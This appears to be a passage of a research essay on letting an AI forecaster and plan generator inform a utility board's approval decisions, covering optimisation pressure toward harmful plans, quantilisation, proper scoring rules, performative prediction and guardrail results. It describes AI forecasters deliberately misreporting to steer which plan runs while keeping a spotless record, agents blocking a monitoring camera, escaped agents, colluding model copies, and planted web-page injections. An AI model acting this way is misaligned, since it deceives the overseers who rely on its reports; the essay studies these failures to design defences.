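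Shah also found it strange to say that Yudkowsky, if he were much more intelligent, would be unable to write a plan that helped an alien civilisation and still let the aliens correct it. If such a plan is possible, an effective plan need not resist correction, though a search for effectiveness alone might still find one that does.

### How harmful plans are distributed

The premise that some of the best-scoring plans succeed through unwanted effects is an assumption about how such plans are distributed across scores. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 is harmful, meaning that it has a serious effect nobody asked about, and that ordinary plans' scores average 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose too that the scores are accurate, so the search doesn't favour overestimated plans. The table shows how common harmful plans are among those that reach a given score if harmful plans average 60,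 50 or 40.

| Minimum score | Ordinary plans that reach it | Harmful share if they average 60 | If they average 50 | If they average 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 80 | 1 in 740 | 1.7% | 0.1% | 0.002% |
| 100 | 1 in 3.5 million | 10% | 0.1% | 0.0003% |
| 120 | 1 in 780 billion | 44% | 0.1% | 0.00005% |

If harmful effects help plans score well, searching harder makes harmful plans much more common among the top scorers. If harmful effects don't change the score, searching harder is no more dangerous than picking a plan at random. If they lower the score, perhaps because harming a hospital causes lawsuits and delays, searching harder is safer.

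All three cases seem possible, and which one holds probably depends on the goal. Taking a neighbour's water does help keep a district supplied. Yudkowsky generally expects something like the first case, arguing that more resources and less interference help with almost any goal, so a plan that secures them will tend to score higher. This is plausible when the score counts only the goal. The board could weaken the effect by also scoring the consequences it cares about, but it could include only those it had thought of.

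Researchers could test this view in a detailed simulation of a water district. They would score plans on cost and supply, leave water quality and water pressure at hospitals out of the score, and take the highest-scoring plan from batches of 10, 1,000 and 100,000. If the unscored harms grew steadily with batch size, that would support Yudkowsky. They could also compare generators trained on results with generators trained only to predict what engineers write.

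The Camera Dropbox experiment by Farquhar and colleagues is a small piece of evidence of this kind, since agents blocked the camera more often as they optimised over more future steps. But the researchers built the option of blocking the camera into the environment, so the experiment shows that stronger optimisation can find a harmful plan, not how common such plans are elsewhere. The escaped agents that Bengio described are closer to real use, but they acted for themselves, and nobody has shown how often they would have written such plans for a person to approve.

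A reassuring result from today's systems might not persuade Yudkowsky or Soares. In 2021, Soares expected a fairly sudden change once AI could make deep, coherent plans, and he thought systems built from many shallow patterns would neither save the world nor destroy it. He admitted he had been surprised by how much those systems could do. If he is right about the change, harm could stay flat across every test researchers can run now and rise later.

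### Restricting the search

One way to avoid relying on the distribution is to have people write the plans and the machine only rank them. Suppose the utility's engineers write 50 plans, each with the same one-in-1,000 chance of a serious hidden effect. The chance that the list contains a harmful plan is about 5 per cent, so the chance of choosing one can't be higher, however strongly the ranking favours such plans. Among 5,000 machine-written plans with the same rate of harm, at least one is almost certain to be harmful. People who write a plan also usually know why each step is there.

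The drawback is that the list leaves out good plans. With the ordinary scores in the table, the best of 50 plans would average about 72 and the best of a million about 99. If the board needs a score of 100, its engineers will almost never write a plan that reaches it.

A looser version lets the machine write plans but discards any that the engineers don't understand. This could allow useful ideas that nobody at the utility had thought of. If the utility adds understanding to the score, the search will favour plans that make engineers feel they understand, as Yudkowsky warned. If the engineers judge understanding separately, this effect is weaker, but it returns when the machine keeps submitting plans until one passes.

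Developers could also limit how hard the search optimises. Yudkowsky included "mild optimization" in a list of properties that might stop a system from resisting correction, though he thought some of them might be hard to combine with powerful planning. In one version, called quantilisation, the machine starts from a trusted source of plans, such as those that engineers normally write, and picks at random from the best tenth instead of choosing the single best plan. If one plan in 1,000 from that source is harmful, at most one in 100 of the best tenth is harmful, even if all the harmful plans fall in that tenth. In general, if a fraction ε of the plans is harmful and the machine picks from the best fraction q, the chance of picking a harmful one is at most ε/q.

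This bound holds even if every harmful plan scores higher than every safe one, but it becomes useless for hard goals. To reach an expected score of 100, the machine would have to pick from about the best one in 3.5 million ordinary plans, and the bound would then exceed one. The risk also adds up over many uses. If each choice has one chance in 100 of being harmful, 100 independent choices would include at least one harmful plan about 63 per cent of the time. The trusted source also has to be trustworthy, which is easier to believe if the plans come from the utility's own engineers than if they come from a model trained on results.

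### Plans that people can check

People can check much ordinary, useful planning, for example by tracing an old pipe on a map or comparing a timetable with the available crews. Machines can check some outputs, as Yudkowsky accepted in his debate with Ngo. He said that if a machine-readable proof of one theorem could save the world, he would immediately make finding it the main line of research, because a system for finding proofs seemed much easier to build without dangerous goals.

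He didn't believe that checkable plans would be enough. In his view, once a few groups can build AI as generally capable as people, they will have between three months and two years before someone else builds a version that destroys the world. They would have to use their own AI to prevent this, and he thought any plan that could do so would be too complicated to check. He told Ngo that it would be easy to build a safe system if one with no capabilities could save the world.

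Shah gave examples of AI help that seemed to him safe and useful. An AI could give readable names to the parts of a neural network, rewrite the network as code that people could follow, or look for inputs that make another AI behave badly. Yudkowsky replied that researchers had always planned to do such things and that he didn't expect them to be enough. He also said that if help with reading the scientific literature were enough to prevent extinction, people should already be spending at least $50 million on it.

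His argument is much weaker for a utility that wants new pumps than for a group that wants to stop every dangerous AI project on Earth. The utility can reject a plan it doesn't understand and lose some money by accepting a slower one, but a group that believed it had only months might feel unable to reject the one plan that seemed likely to work.

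## Does a forecaster stay honest when its forecasts decide which plan runs?

A board that votes based on forecasts needs a forecaster that scores best by reporting its true estimates. Statisticians have solved this problem for forecasts that don't affect the outcome, such as weather forecasts. Their solution fails when the board uses the forecasts to choose a plan, because the choice determines which forecasts anyone can check.

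### Scoring an honest forecast

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. One common rule gives 1 − (f − y)², where f is the forecast probability of success, and y is 1 if the plan succeeds and 0 if it fails. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.96 after a success and 0.36 after a failure. If the plan really succeeds with probability p, the expected score is:

1 − (f − p)² − p(1 − p)

The forecaster chooses only f, so it scores highest by reporting p. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the honest one. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat payment of $5 for any forecast is also proper, but it gives the forecaster no reason to be accurate. A rule is strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. The rule above is strictly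 proper, and so is the logarithmic rule that developers use to train language models.

The last term, p(1 − p), measures how unpredictable the outcome is. An honest forecaster expects to score 0.75 on an even chance and 1 on a certainty. This difference does no harm as long as the forecaster can't choose what it has to forecast. In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point to a 1956 paper in which John McCarthy explicitly assumes that neither the forecaster nor the client can influence the predicted event.

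A prediction is called performative if it changes the outcome it predicts. For example, a forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers down other roads and so prove wrong. When a board chooses between plans based on forecasts of their results, every forecast is performative because it affects which plan runs.

### How misreporting pays

Suppose a board must choose between two plans. The forecaster knows that plan A would succeed with probability 0.6 and plan B with probability 0.1. The board runs whichever plan has the higher forecast, then scores that plan's forecast.

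| Report for A | Report for B | Plan that runs | Expected score | Real chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.10 | A | 0.76 | 0.6 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | B | 0.91 | 0.1 |
| 0.60 | 0.61 | B | 0.65 | 0.1 |

If the forecaster reports honestly, the board runs plan A, which has a 0.6 chance of success, and the forecaster's expected score is 0.76. If it reports A's chance as 0.05, the board runs plan B, which has a 0.1 chance of success. The expected score then rises to 0.91, because B's failure is easier to predict than A's success. The false forecast for A doesn't lower the score because A never runs. Overstating B's chance would also get B chosen, but that forecast would be scored against B's outcome, and the error would lower the score.

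A good track record does not protect against this. Over 100 such choices, about ten of the plans that ran would succeed, as forecast. An auditor who compared forecasts with outcomes would find the forecaster very accurate, because A would never run and its false figure would never be tested.

The incentive disappears when the best plan is also the most predictable. If A's chance of success were 0.95, honest reports would earn about 0.95 and the forecaster would gain nothing by steering the board to B. The conflict is worst for ambitious plans with middling odds, especially if the board could also choose to do nothing, since the forecaster can be almost certain that doing nothing will fail. Hudson (2024) notes in *Joint Scoring Rules* that a powerful forecaster rewarded this way might, at the extreme, favour outcomes in which people are dead, because dead people are easy to predict.

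The same problem affects decision markets, an idea of the economist Robin Hanson, in which traders bet on what would follow from each possible action. The client uses the market's forecasts to pick an action and cancels the bets on the others. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is 1/3. If she corrects only the solar forecast, the company invests in wind, which cancels her bet on solar, and she earns nothing. If she also claims that wind has no chance, the company invests in solar, the worse option, and her expected profit is 2/9 of a point.

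### What conditioning on the plan solves

An unconditional forecast may have no correct answer. Boeken and colleagues imagine policymakers who impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of many Covid-19 cases is above one half. In this simplified example, distancing always prevents the cases, and without it they always occur. A forecast above one half therefore leads to few cases, while any other forecast leads to many, so no probability is correct. If the policymakers instead ask for a separate forecast for each policy, the correct probabilities are 0 with distancing and 1 without it, whichever policy they choose.

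Boeken and colleagues prove when this works in general, using causal diagrams that show which things may influence which. Every process that fits a diagram has a correct conditional forecast only if the forecast influences the outcome solely through whatever it is conditioned on. If a board asks about "plan A", the forecast must therefore affect the result only through the board's vote. The condition fails if contractors relax after reading that success is likely. The board might restore it by asking about "plan A, with the forecast kept from the contractors".

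Hudson gives a more everyday example of a description that is too coarse. A professor asks for a forecast of how much he will enjoy lunch at each restaurant nearby, but doesn't say what he will order. A forecast that he won't enjoy one restaurant might lead him to order something cheap there, which he then doesn't enjoy. If he specifies the dish as well as the restaurant, the forecast can't come true by changing what he orders.

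Conditioning guarantees that an honest answer exists, but not that honesty gets the best score, as in the two-plan example, where both forecasts were conditional. Boeken and colleagues also prove that if a client may respond to forecasts in any way at all, no ordinary scoring rule can guarantee honesty even about the plan that runs. Their proof uses a client who chooses an easily predicted plan only after receiving one particular false forecast for it. Few boards would behave this way, but the proof shows that certifying a scoring rule requires knowing something about how the client decides.

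Most boards would run the plan that looks best. The central result for them comes from *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, by Othman and Sandholm (2010). As Boeken and colleagues generalise it, no scoring rule for a single forecaster can strictly reward accuracy about plans that never run. If A is going to run whether the forecaster gives B a probability of 0.1 or 0.4, no outcome will distinguish the two reports. Hudson describes a more damaging result from the same paper, that a symmetric score (one that doesn't depend on which outcomes the board likes) can't even guarantee that the board ends up with its best plan.

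Removing the reward for predictability partly fixes this. The expected score contains a penalty for error, (f − p)², and a penalty for unpredictability, p(1 − p). Boeken and colleagues propose estimating the second penalty and cancelling it. The forecaster then gains nothing by steering the board from A to B, but it still isn't penalized for a false forecast for A. To estimate how unpredictable a plan is, the client must observe it at least twice under the same forecast. A website that shows one of two offers to thousands of visitors can do this easily, but a utility that replaces a pumping station once cannot.

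### Running plans at random

A board can reward honesty about every plan if it gives every plan some chance of running. Chen and colleagues show that it must do this to give strict incentives for honesty in every forecast. Suppose the board picks between two plans at random, running the one with the higher forecast with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. It then divides the score for the plan that runs by that plan's probability of running, a correction known as inverse-probability weighting.

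If a plan has a one in 20 chance of running, its score is multiplied by 20 when it runs, so each plan contributes its full score on average, whichever one the board favours. Honest reports give an expected total of 0.76 + 0.91 = 1.67. Reporting A as 0.05 still makes B the favourite, but A's expected contribution falls to 0.46 and the total to 1.37. The forecaster can still influence the choice, but it no longer gains by doing so.

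In return, the board must sometimes run a plan that it thinks is bad. Here that lowers the overall chance of success only from 0.6 to 0.575, which would be acceptable if the board were choosing between two advertisements, but not if the worse plan might poison a water supply. Hudson observes that human decision-makers often can't commit to running a sufficiently bad plan, however rarely.

If the bad plan is made so rare that it has one chance in 10,000 of running, its score is multiplied by 10,000 when it does run, and a developer would need an enormous number of decisions to learn anything from such scores. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021) scales market payouts in the same way, so a security tied to a plan with a 0.05 chance of running pays $20 if the plan runs and the named outcome occurs, and nothing otherwise. *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent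 Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) used strictly proper scores of this general kind to train software agents in simulations, where random choices do little harm. Each agent held part of the information needed for a decision.

The board must also know the probability with which it chooses each plan. A committee that debates and then votes doesn't know these probabilities, so it would have to make the final choice by lottery, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of requiring permission. It could first rule out any plan it would never accept and draw lots among the rest. But if it uses the forecasts to decide what to rule out, the forecaster can have A removed by reporting it as 0.05, and no later score will correct the error because A will never run.

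### Giving the forecaster a share in the result

The board can keep running its favourite plan if it rewards the forecaster according to the result. Suppose the forecaster earns 1 point when the chosen plan succeeds and nothing when it fails. Steering the board from A to B would then cut the forecaster's expected score from 0.6 to 0.1. Boeken and colleagues credit Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer with proving that honest reporting is optimal under this kind of reward when the forecast affects the outcome only through the choice of plan.

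Some dishonest reports are also optimal, however. The forecaster could put A at 0.11 or 0.99 and still earn 0.6, since A would run either way. Boeken and colleagues therefore add a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is 0.4 times the score used earlier, honest reports earn 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.76 = 0.904, while steering the board to B earns 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.91 = 0.464. The weight on accuracy must be smaller than the gap in value between any two plans, so the board must know a lower limit for that gap in advance. If two plans might differ by only 0.01, the bonus would be too small to matter much.

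Chen and colleagues analyse a simpler arrangement, in which a single expert recommends a plan instead of giving probabilities. They show that, for a broad class of preferences, payments can make recommending the client's preferred plan the expert's best choice, without a lottery. But without the probabilities, the board would be much less able to judge the recommendation for itself.

These payments give the forecaster a stake in outcomes, which Bengio and colleagues designed their Predictor to avoid. A forecaster paid for success gains from anything that makes success more likely, and it may be able to do that in ways other than forecasting honestly, such as wording an answer so that inspectors leave the project alone. The board must also express its preferences as payments before the plan runs, so if it overlooks a harm, the forecaster's payment won't reflect that harm. Hudson adds that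 the scheme can fail if an outcome changes what the client wants or the client's ability to report the result honestly.

Some forecasters have a stake in the decision apart from any payment for their forecasts. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in the park, or in a hired banquet hall if rain is likely. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner and benefits if the mayor hires it. Suppose this benefit is worth 10 points to the forecaster. The mayor can give the forecaster 10 points whenever she chooses the park, and score the forecast in the usual way. The forecaster then gains the same 10 points either way, and no longer has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

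This works because the mayor knows the size of the favour. If it is actually worth 15 points, an incentive of 5 points remains. Boutilier derives limits on how far the forecaster will misreport, and how much the client will lose, when the client only roughly knows the forecaster's interests. The mayor's case is also easier than the board's because the ceremony doesn't change the weather. The board wouldn't know what to compensate for with an AI that might have acquired a goal nobody intended.

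### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each its own score minus the average score of the others. With two forecasters and the rule used above, the first receives (f₂ − y)² − (f₁ − y)², and the second receives the negative of that. Any benefit from an easily predicted plan goes to both, so it cancels out. The board judges each plan by the most favourable forecast it received and runs the plan that looks best.

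If both forecasters are honest in the two-plan example, A runs and each expects to score zero. If both report A as 0.05, B runs and each still expects zero, so steering the choice gains them nothing. Either one can do better if it switches to its honest forecast of 0.6 for A. The board then runs A, and the honest forecaster gains about 0.30 on average from its rival's error. If one forecaster instead reports B as 0.7 to get it chosen, it loses 0.36 to an honest rival.

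The main theorem generalises this reasoning. In an equilibrium, no forecaster can do better by changing only its own report. If there are two or more forecasters and they know the true probabilities, then in every equilibrium the board chooses its best plan and receives honest forecasts for it. Forecasts for the other plans may be wrong, but only within limits, because a rival could exploit a large enough error. Hudson also proves that no symmetric rule without this zero-sum competition can achieve the result, and infers that incentives for honesty are very unlikely to arise by accident.

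The method could handle long lists of plans, because the board can ask about two halves of the list, keep the better half and repeat. A list of 1,000 plans would take about ten rounds. The board can also create strict incentives for honesty about several plans by choosing at random. Unlike the scheme of Chen and colleagues, this method lets the board limit the draw to plans it would accept if it knew the truth.

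The conditions are demanding. A board might not want to ignore the less favourable of two forecasts, especially as the more favourable one is more likely to be an overestimate when both contain errors. Hudson shows that a board with two forecasters can average their forecasts instead if its preferences satisfy a standard axiom of rational choice. With more than two forecasters, either groups of them must be able to coordinate their reports or the board must sometimes leave one forecaster out at random.

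The theorems also assume the forecasters have the same information. If they don't, competition can reward steering. Suppose both forecasters know A's chance is 0.6, but only the first knows B's is 0.1. The second believes it is 0.5. If both report what they believe, the averages are 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so A runs and neither gains. But the first forecaster could report 0 for A and 0.11 for B. The averages would then be 0.30 and 0.305, so B would run, and the first forecaster would expect to gain 0.16 because its rival is wrong about B. The board would again get the plan with a one-in-ten chance. Hudson names differing information as the main theoretical question left open.

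Competition offers less protection if the forecasters share a goal other than scoring well. They can't both raise their scores by cooperating, but the theorem assumes that a high score is each forecaster's only goal. Two copies of one model might share a hidden goal, just as they would share a blind spot.

Hudson tested the method in a toy environment with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly initialised neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated client with randomly generated preferences usually chose actions that the forecasts made look good. Training deliberately rewarded steering by adjusting each model based on how its predictions changed the client's choice as well as how accurate they were.

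Without competition, the models became very accurate about whichever action the client chose. Their accuracy across all eight actions improved at first and then fell sharply, and the client's results stopped improving at about that point. With competition, accuracy across all actions kept rising, and so did the client's results. The two-plan example predicts this pattern, including the misleadingly good record on actions the client took.

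In a second experiment, Hudson began with models that had already learned to steer. Training each model against an identical copy of itself reduced the steering about as much as ignoring the effect of forecasts on the client's choice. Training on two slightly different predictions from the same model worked faster and gave better results, perhaps because the client then chose a wider range of actions. The results held when Hudson changed the scoring rule, used more than two predictions or let the client average them. The models were very small, and there is no reason to think they understood what they were doing.

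### When training creates the incentive

The scoring results are about a forecaster that picks its reports to maximise its score. Whether a trained AI behaves like that depends on what its developers do with the scores. The problem arises most directly when a forecast influences a choice, and the developers score the forecast against the result and then use the score to change the forecaster or choose which version to keep.

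If developers compared an honest version of the forecaster with one that reports A as 0.05, and let each advise on 20 choices like the one above, the dishonest version would have the better average score about 99 times in 100. Reinforcement learning on the scores would also push a single model toward steering choices with false forecasts.

Ordinary retraining on records of past projects is safer. Each update treats the recorded outcome as given, so the results of plan B move its forecast towards 0.1 and give no reason to lower the forecast for plan A. Boeken and colleagues prove that such retraining reaches correct forecasts if there is enough data, the model is flexible enough, the forecasts affect outcomes only through the choice of plan, and every plan always has some chance of running.

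A board that always runs the best-looking plan violates the last condition. If the forecaster makes an innocent error and puts A at 0.05, the board will run B and collect data about B. After 1,000 rounds, the figure for A will still be just as wrong. A forecaster that deliberately steered the board would leave it with the same false number and the same impressive record, so the board couldn't tell from outcomes alone whether the error was innocent.

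Scientist AI's consequence-invariant training removes the direct incentive, because a forecaster that learns only from fixed data gains nothing within a training run by misreporting A. But Hudson identifies several ways steering might appear even if developers never train for it directly. Competition between companies could select for steering, since customers may prefer the forecaster with the better record. A model might also learn to search for the answer with the best expected score, or developers might switch to training methods that reward influence.

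A model trained on historical records might learn to report the probability of an outcome, or it might learn to give the answer that will score best. Both rules lead to the same forecasts on those records, because no answer could have changed what happened. They differ only after deployment, when a forecast can influence the board. Training can't penalise a model for learning the second rule if nothing in the data separates it from the first. Consequence-invariant training doesn't favour a model that would steer the board, but it may not discourage one either. How often models learn the second rule is an empirical question that can't be settled with small networks like Hudson's.

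### Forecasts that make themselves true

Even when only one plan is on the table, a published forecast can change its result. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. If the paper prints a probability of p, the real probability becomes

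p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The newspaper can print 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, and whichever it prints will turn out to be correct. Oesterheld and colleagues call such self-fulfilling forecasts fixed points and treat them as the standard of honesty.

A strictly proper score doesn't reliably lead to any of them. Under the rule used above, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 would each have an expected score of 0.91. But if the paper announced that a run was certain, the real probability would rise to 0.946, and so would the expected score. A forecaster that maximised its score would therefore exaggerate the danger and very probably bring down the bank, whereas an honest forecast of 0.1 would have left it with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding a run.

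Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect outcomes, the forecast with the best expected score is almost never a fixed point, unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly 0 or 1. They also simulated 1,000 cases with five possible outcomes, where the real probabilities depended on the forecast in a randomly chosen linear way. In the 948 cases that produced results, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the real probabilities was 0.100, and in a quarter of them it was more than 0.138. A distance of 0.1 could mean that a forecast puts one outcome about 7 percentage points too high and another 7 points too low. Forecasts needn't affect real outcomes linearly, so these figures give only a rough idea of the size of the problem.

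If a question has two possible answers and there is a limit on how strongly the forecast affects the outcome, a scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as the client likes. Such rules reward accuracy far more at some probabilities than at others, so a model trained on one might forecast badly at probabilities where accuracy has little effect on its score. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for questions with three or more possible answers.

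Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, considers adding audits. In one of his models, the real probability moves part of the way towards the forecast. If the probability starts at 0.70 and moves a fifth of the way, the best-scoring forecast is 0.77, which raises the real probability to 0.71. An audit that penalises the forecaster for how far its forecast is from the original 0.70 reduces the exaggeration. Replacing the score with a flat fee, minus the audit penalty, removes the exaggeration entirely. But the auditor would need some independent knowledge of the original probability, and Chan says it is unclear how to impose such a penalty on an algorithm.

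Changing the training procedure may be more practical. Oesterheld and colleagues describe methods that hold the current outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the forecast to match them, then repeat with the new probabilities. Under suitable conditions, these methods settle on a fixed point without favouring the one that scores best. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.5 leads to a real probability of 0.476, and repeated correction lowers the forecast to 0.1. A first forecast of 0.7 leads to a real probability of 0.718, and repeated correction raises the forecast to 0.9.

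Both results are honest, but what happens to the bank then depends on an arbitrary starting guess. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer one to the other, so someone has to decide which to publish, if either. A utility's board could often avoid that decision by keeping the forecast confidential until the works are finished, but the households that bear the risk would not see the figure until then.

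## Are forecasts accurate enough to base permission on?

An honest forecaster can still be wrong, and a long search tends to select the plans that the forecaster overrates, as with the utility's machine-written variants. An average error of zero over 500 past projects is therefore only weak evidence that the forecast for the top plan on a long list is accurate.

### Why the best-looking plan disappoints

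Suppose a machine writes 1,000 equally good plans for the pumping station, and the forecaster's errors are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The plan with the highest forecast will be overrated by about 3.2 standard deviations on average, compared with about 1.5 if there are only ten plans. If the standard deviation is 5 points on the board's scale, where plan B scored 73 and plan A scored 66, the top plan of the 1,000 will be overrated by about 16 points on average.

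Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse. If the plans really are equally good, the board loses nothing by choosing the overrated one. But the board may also compare that plan with something outside the list, such as a limit on risk or the option of keeping the old station. The error that put the plan at the top of the list may then make it pass a comparison it should fail.

Plans usually differ in quality. If their true values also have a standard deviation of 1, the best-looking of 1,000 plans will have a forecast about 4.6 above the average plan but a true value only about 2.3 above it, half the forecast improvement. The board could correct for this by halving each forecast's distance from the average. Bengio and colleagues want their Predictor to match the Bayesian posterior. A forecaster that did so would already have made this correction if its prior suited the plans it judged,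 which is harder to ensure when a generator searches for unusual plans.

Assuming that errors are normally distributed is also fairly favourable to the forecaster. Suppose one plan in 1,000 has some feature that makes the forecaster overrate it by 10. A list of ten plans has a 1 per cent chance of including such a plan, but a list of 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance. When a list includes one, it will almost always rank first. Errors also tend to be larger for unfamiliar plans. If the forecaster's errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 on 500 familiar plans and 2 on 500 novel ones, it will overrate the best-looking familiar plan by about 1.5 and the best-looking novel plan by about 6. The search will therefore nearly always pick a novel plan.

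Developers can subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's score. To do this, they need to separate two kinds of uncertainty that Wang and colleagues distinguish in their survey, randomness in the environment and gaps in the model's knowledge. A 0.06 chance of supply failure might reflect pumps that break unpredictably, or a model trained on few similar projects. A penalty for gaps in knowledge would counter the bias towards novel plans, but only if the forecaster can identify plans unlike those in its training data.

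The board could also ask a second forecaster about the winning plan. If the two forecasters' errors are independent, choosing the plan by the first forecast doesn't bias the second. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second forecaster will still overrate the best-looking of 1,000 equally good plans by about 1.6 standard deviations of its error.

This problem at least shows up in the forecaster's record, unlike deliberate misreporting, which can leave a flawless record on the plans that run. Suppose each chosen plan was given a 0.9 chance of success, and only 14 of the first 20 succeeded. If the forecasts were right, there would be about a 1 per cent chance of so few successes. However, a utility that replaces one pumping station will never have 20 cases to check.

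### Testing only the action that someone took

The record of a past project shows what happened under one plan, so training tests the forecast only for that plan. But the board has to compare that plan with others that nobody ran. *Action-Consequence Alignment for Reliable Planning and Self-Improving in Latent World Models* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that this difference matters even in simple simulations.

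One experiment tested a trained world model on recorded movements, such as that of a simulated arm. For each movement, the starting state and observed result were held fixed while the action was varied, to measure how closely the model's predictions matched that result. The predictions for some nearby actions matched it better than the prediction for the action that had produced it. In the simulator, however, those nearby actions left the arm farther from the recorded result. A planner using the model to reach that result would therefore have preferred a worse action.

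A model can predict recorded movements well while making little use of the action, because the next image usually looks much like the last one and past actions are often correlated with their circumstances. These models predict a compressed description of the next image, so a model could score perfectly by giving every image the same description. When a model was trained only to predict, with no safeguard against this, planning with it succeeded in 11 per cent of trials with the arm, compared with 14 per cent for random actions.

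The proposed remedy adds a penalty during training. For each recorded movement, the program searches for a nearby action that appears to explain the result better. The penalty applies if, on average, these alternatives fit the results better than the real actions did. Adding it to two existing methods raised success rates in all four simulated environments, by 0.2 to 13.8 percentage points. The smallest gains could easily be due to chance, because the repeated tests varied the planner's random choices but not the training.

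The penalty checks only actions close to the recorded one. A small change in a joint angle is a natural alternative to a robot's last movement, but no similarly small change turns replacing pumps one at a time into shutting down the station.

### What causal structure contributes

Records of past bypass mains can also mislead the board, because other utilities may have installed bypasses mainly where reservoirs were large. Suppose 90 out of 100 past projects had large reservoirs, and a bypass leads to a supply failure with probability 0.05 where the reservoir is large and 0.45 where it is small. The expected failure rate in these records is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.09. But if half of all districts have small reservoirs, imposing a bypass on a randomly chosen district would cause a failure with probability 0.25. Statisticians write this second figure as P(failure | do(bypass)) to distinguish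 the effect of imposing a bypass from the failure rate observed where utilities chose one.

*Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) explains when the two figures agree. If a model takes account of the full state, and nothing hidden affects both the choice and the outcome, ordinary prediction can learn the effects of actions from enough varied data. Causal structure should help most when data are scarce or the actions are new. A causal model learns a separate mechanism for each variable, and an action replaces only the mechanism of the variable it sets. If the utility's model had learned from different projects what happens when someone fills a reservoir and when someone removes a pump, it could combine the two to predict the outcome of a plan that does both.

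Madapathi tested whether forecasts are accurate enough for this in seven artificial systems where the true consequences of actions were known. A planner simulated six candidate actions three steps ahead and rejected any it predicted would be unsafe. If none remained, it did nothing. In the table, 0 means the planner caused no more safety violations than a planner using the true equations, and 1 means it did no better than a planner that assumed actions have no effect.

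| Forecasting model | 10 variables, familiar type of action | 10 variables, new combinations of actions | 20 variables, familiar type of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal, using the observed variables | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.41 |
| Best model without causal structure | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| Causal, using variables it learned itself | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

The gap between 0.25 and 0.31 is within the noise, but the advantage on new combinations is clearer. In the last row, the causal structure covers the wrong variables. Setting the third variable inside the network did not correspond to setting it in the system, so the forecasts of an action's effects were poor. Someone therefore has to choose the variables well. Engineers can probably do that for pumps and reservoirs, but it would be harder for the behaviour of households.

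Even a model that had the true causal diagram scored 0.24 on the smaller systems, because it still had to learn the mechanisms from noisy data. The systems also had the same mathematical form as the causal model, which gave that model an advantage. Madapathi withdrew an earlier claim of a 36-fold safety improvement after finding that the original model had learned no causal links.

### Contests about real events

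Forecasting contests provide the most direct comparison between AI and people. Many use the Brier score, which is the average squared error, so lower scores are better. A forecaster that always gives a probability of 0.5 scores 0.25. According to *Foresight Arena* (2026), superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records) scored 0.096 on a regularly updated set of questions called ForecastBench. The general public scored about 0.121. Leading models of 2024 scored about 0.122 when they could see the crowd's forecasts on questions taken from prediction markets, and 0.136 when they couldn't.

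By those scores, the models of 2024 were roughly level with the public and well behind superforecasters. AI has improved greatly since then, so the gap in late 2026 is probably smaller and may have closed. But even if models clearly outperformed superforecasters, much of the board's question would remain unanswered.

A forecast about an event, such as whether a named utility will have an outage this year, can be checked whatever the forecaster's client decides, but a forecast about a plan can't be checked if the board rejects the plan. A contestant can also use a utility's choice as evidence. A utility that has announced a bypass probably has a large reservoir, so the contestant should lower the forecast for an outage. A board that is still deciding whether to build a bypass can't use its own decision as evidence about its reservoir.

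A plan generator may also search through thousands of plans for the one with the most optimistic forecast, whereas contest organisers don't choose questions that way. Contestants can often consult a crowd forecast or a market price, which seems to have helped the models of 2024, but there will be no betting market on a newly generated pump schedule.

Predicting the results of experiments is closer to the board's task than predicting elections, because experimenters impose a treatment and measure its effect. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) cites a *Nature* paper by Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) titled *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*. Success at this would be especially relevant for treatments unlike any in the training data.

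### A predictive guardrail that helped

Researchers have also used forecasts to control AI agents that operate computers, where they can measure whether the agents become safer. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes a computer's main Python installation to make one project run, which may later break other services that depend on the old version. The paper's guardrail uses a language model to predict both the immediate result of an action and its effect on the rest of the task, then compares these predictions with written safety policies. If an action looks too risky, the guardrail returns it to the agent with advice on changing both the action and the wider plan.

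The researchers tested the guardrail on an agent built with GPT-4o. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, the agent followed the safety policies in 99 per cent of tasks with the guardrail, up from 87 per cent without it, and completed 35 per cent, up from 22. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and completion from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. A language model judged compliance in both tests.

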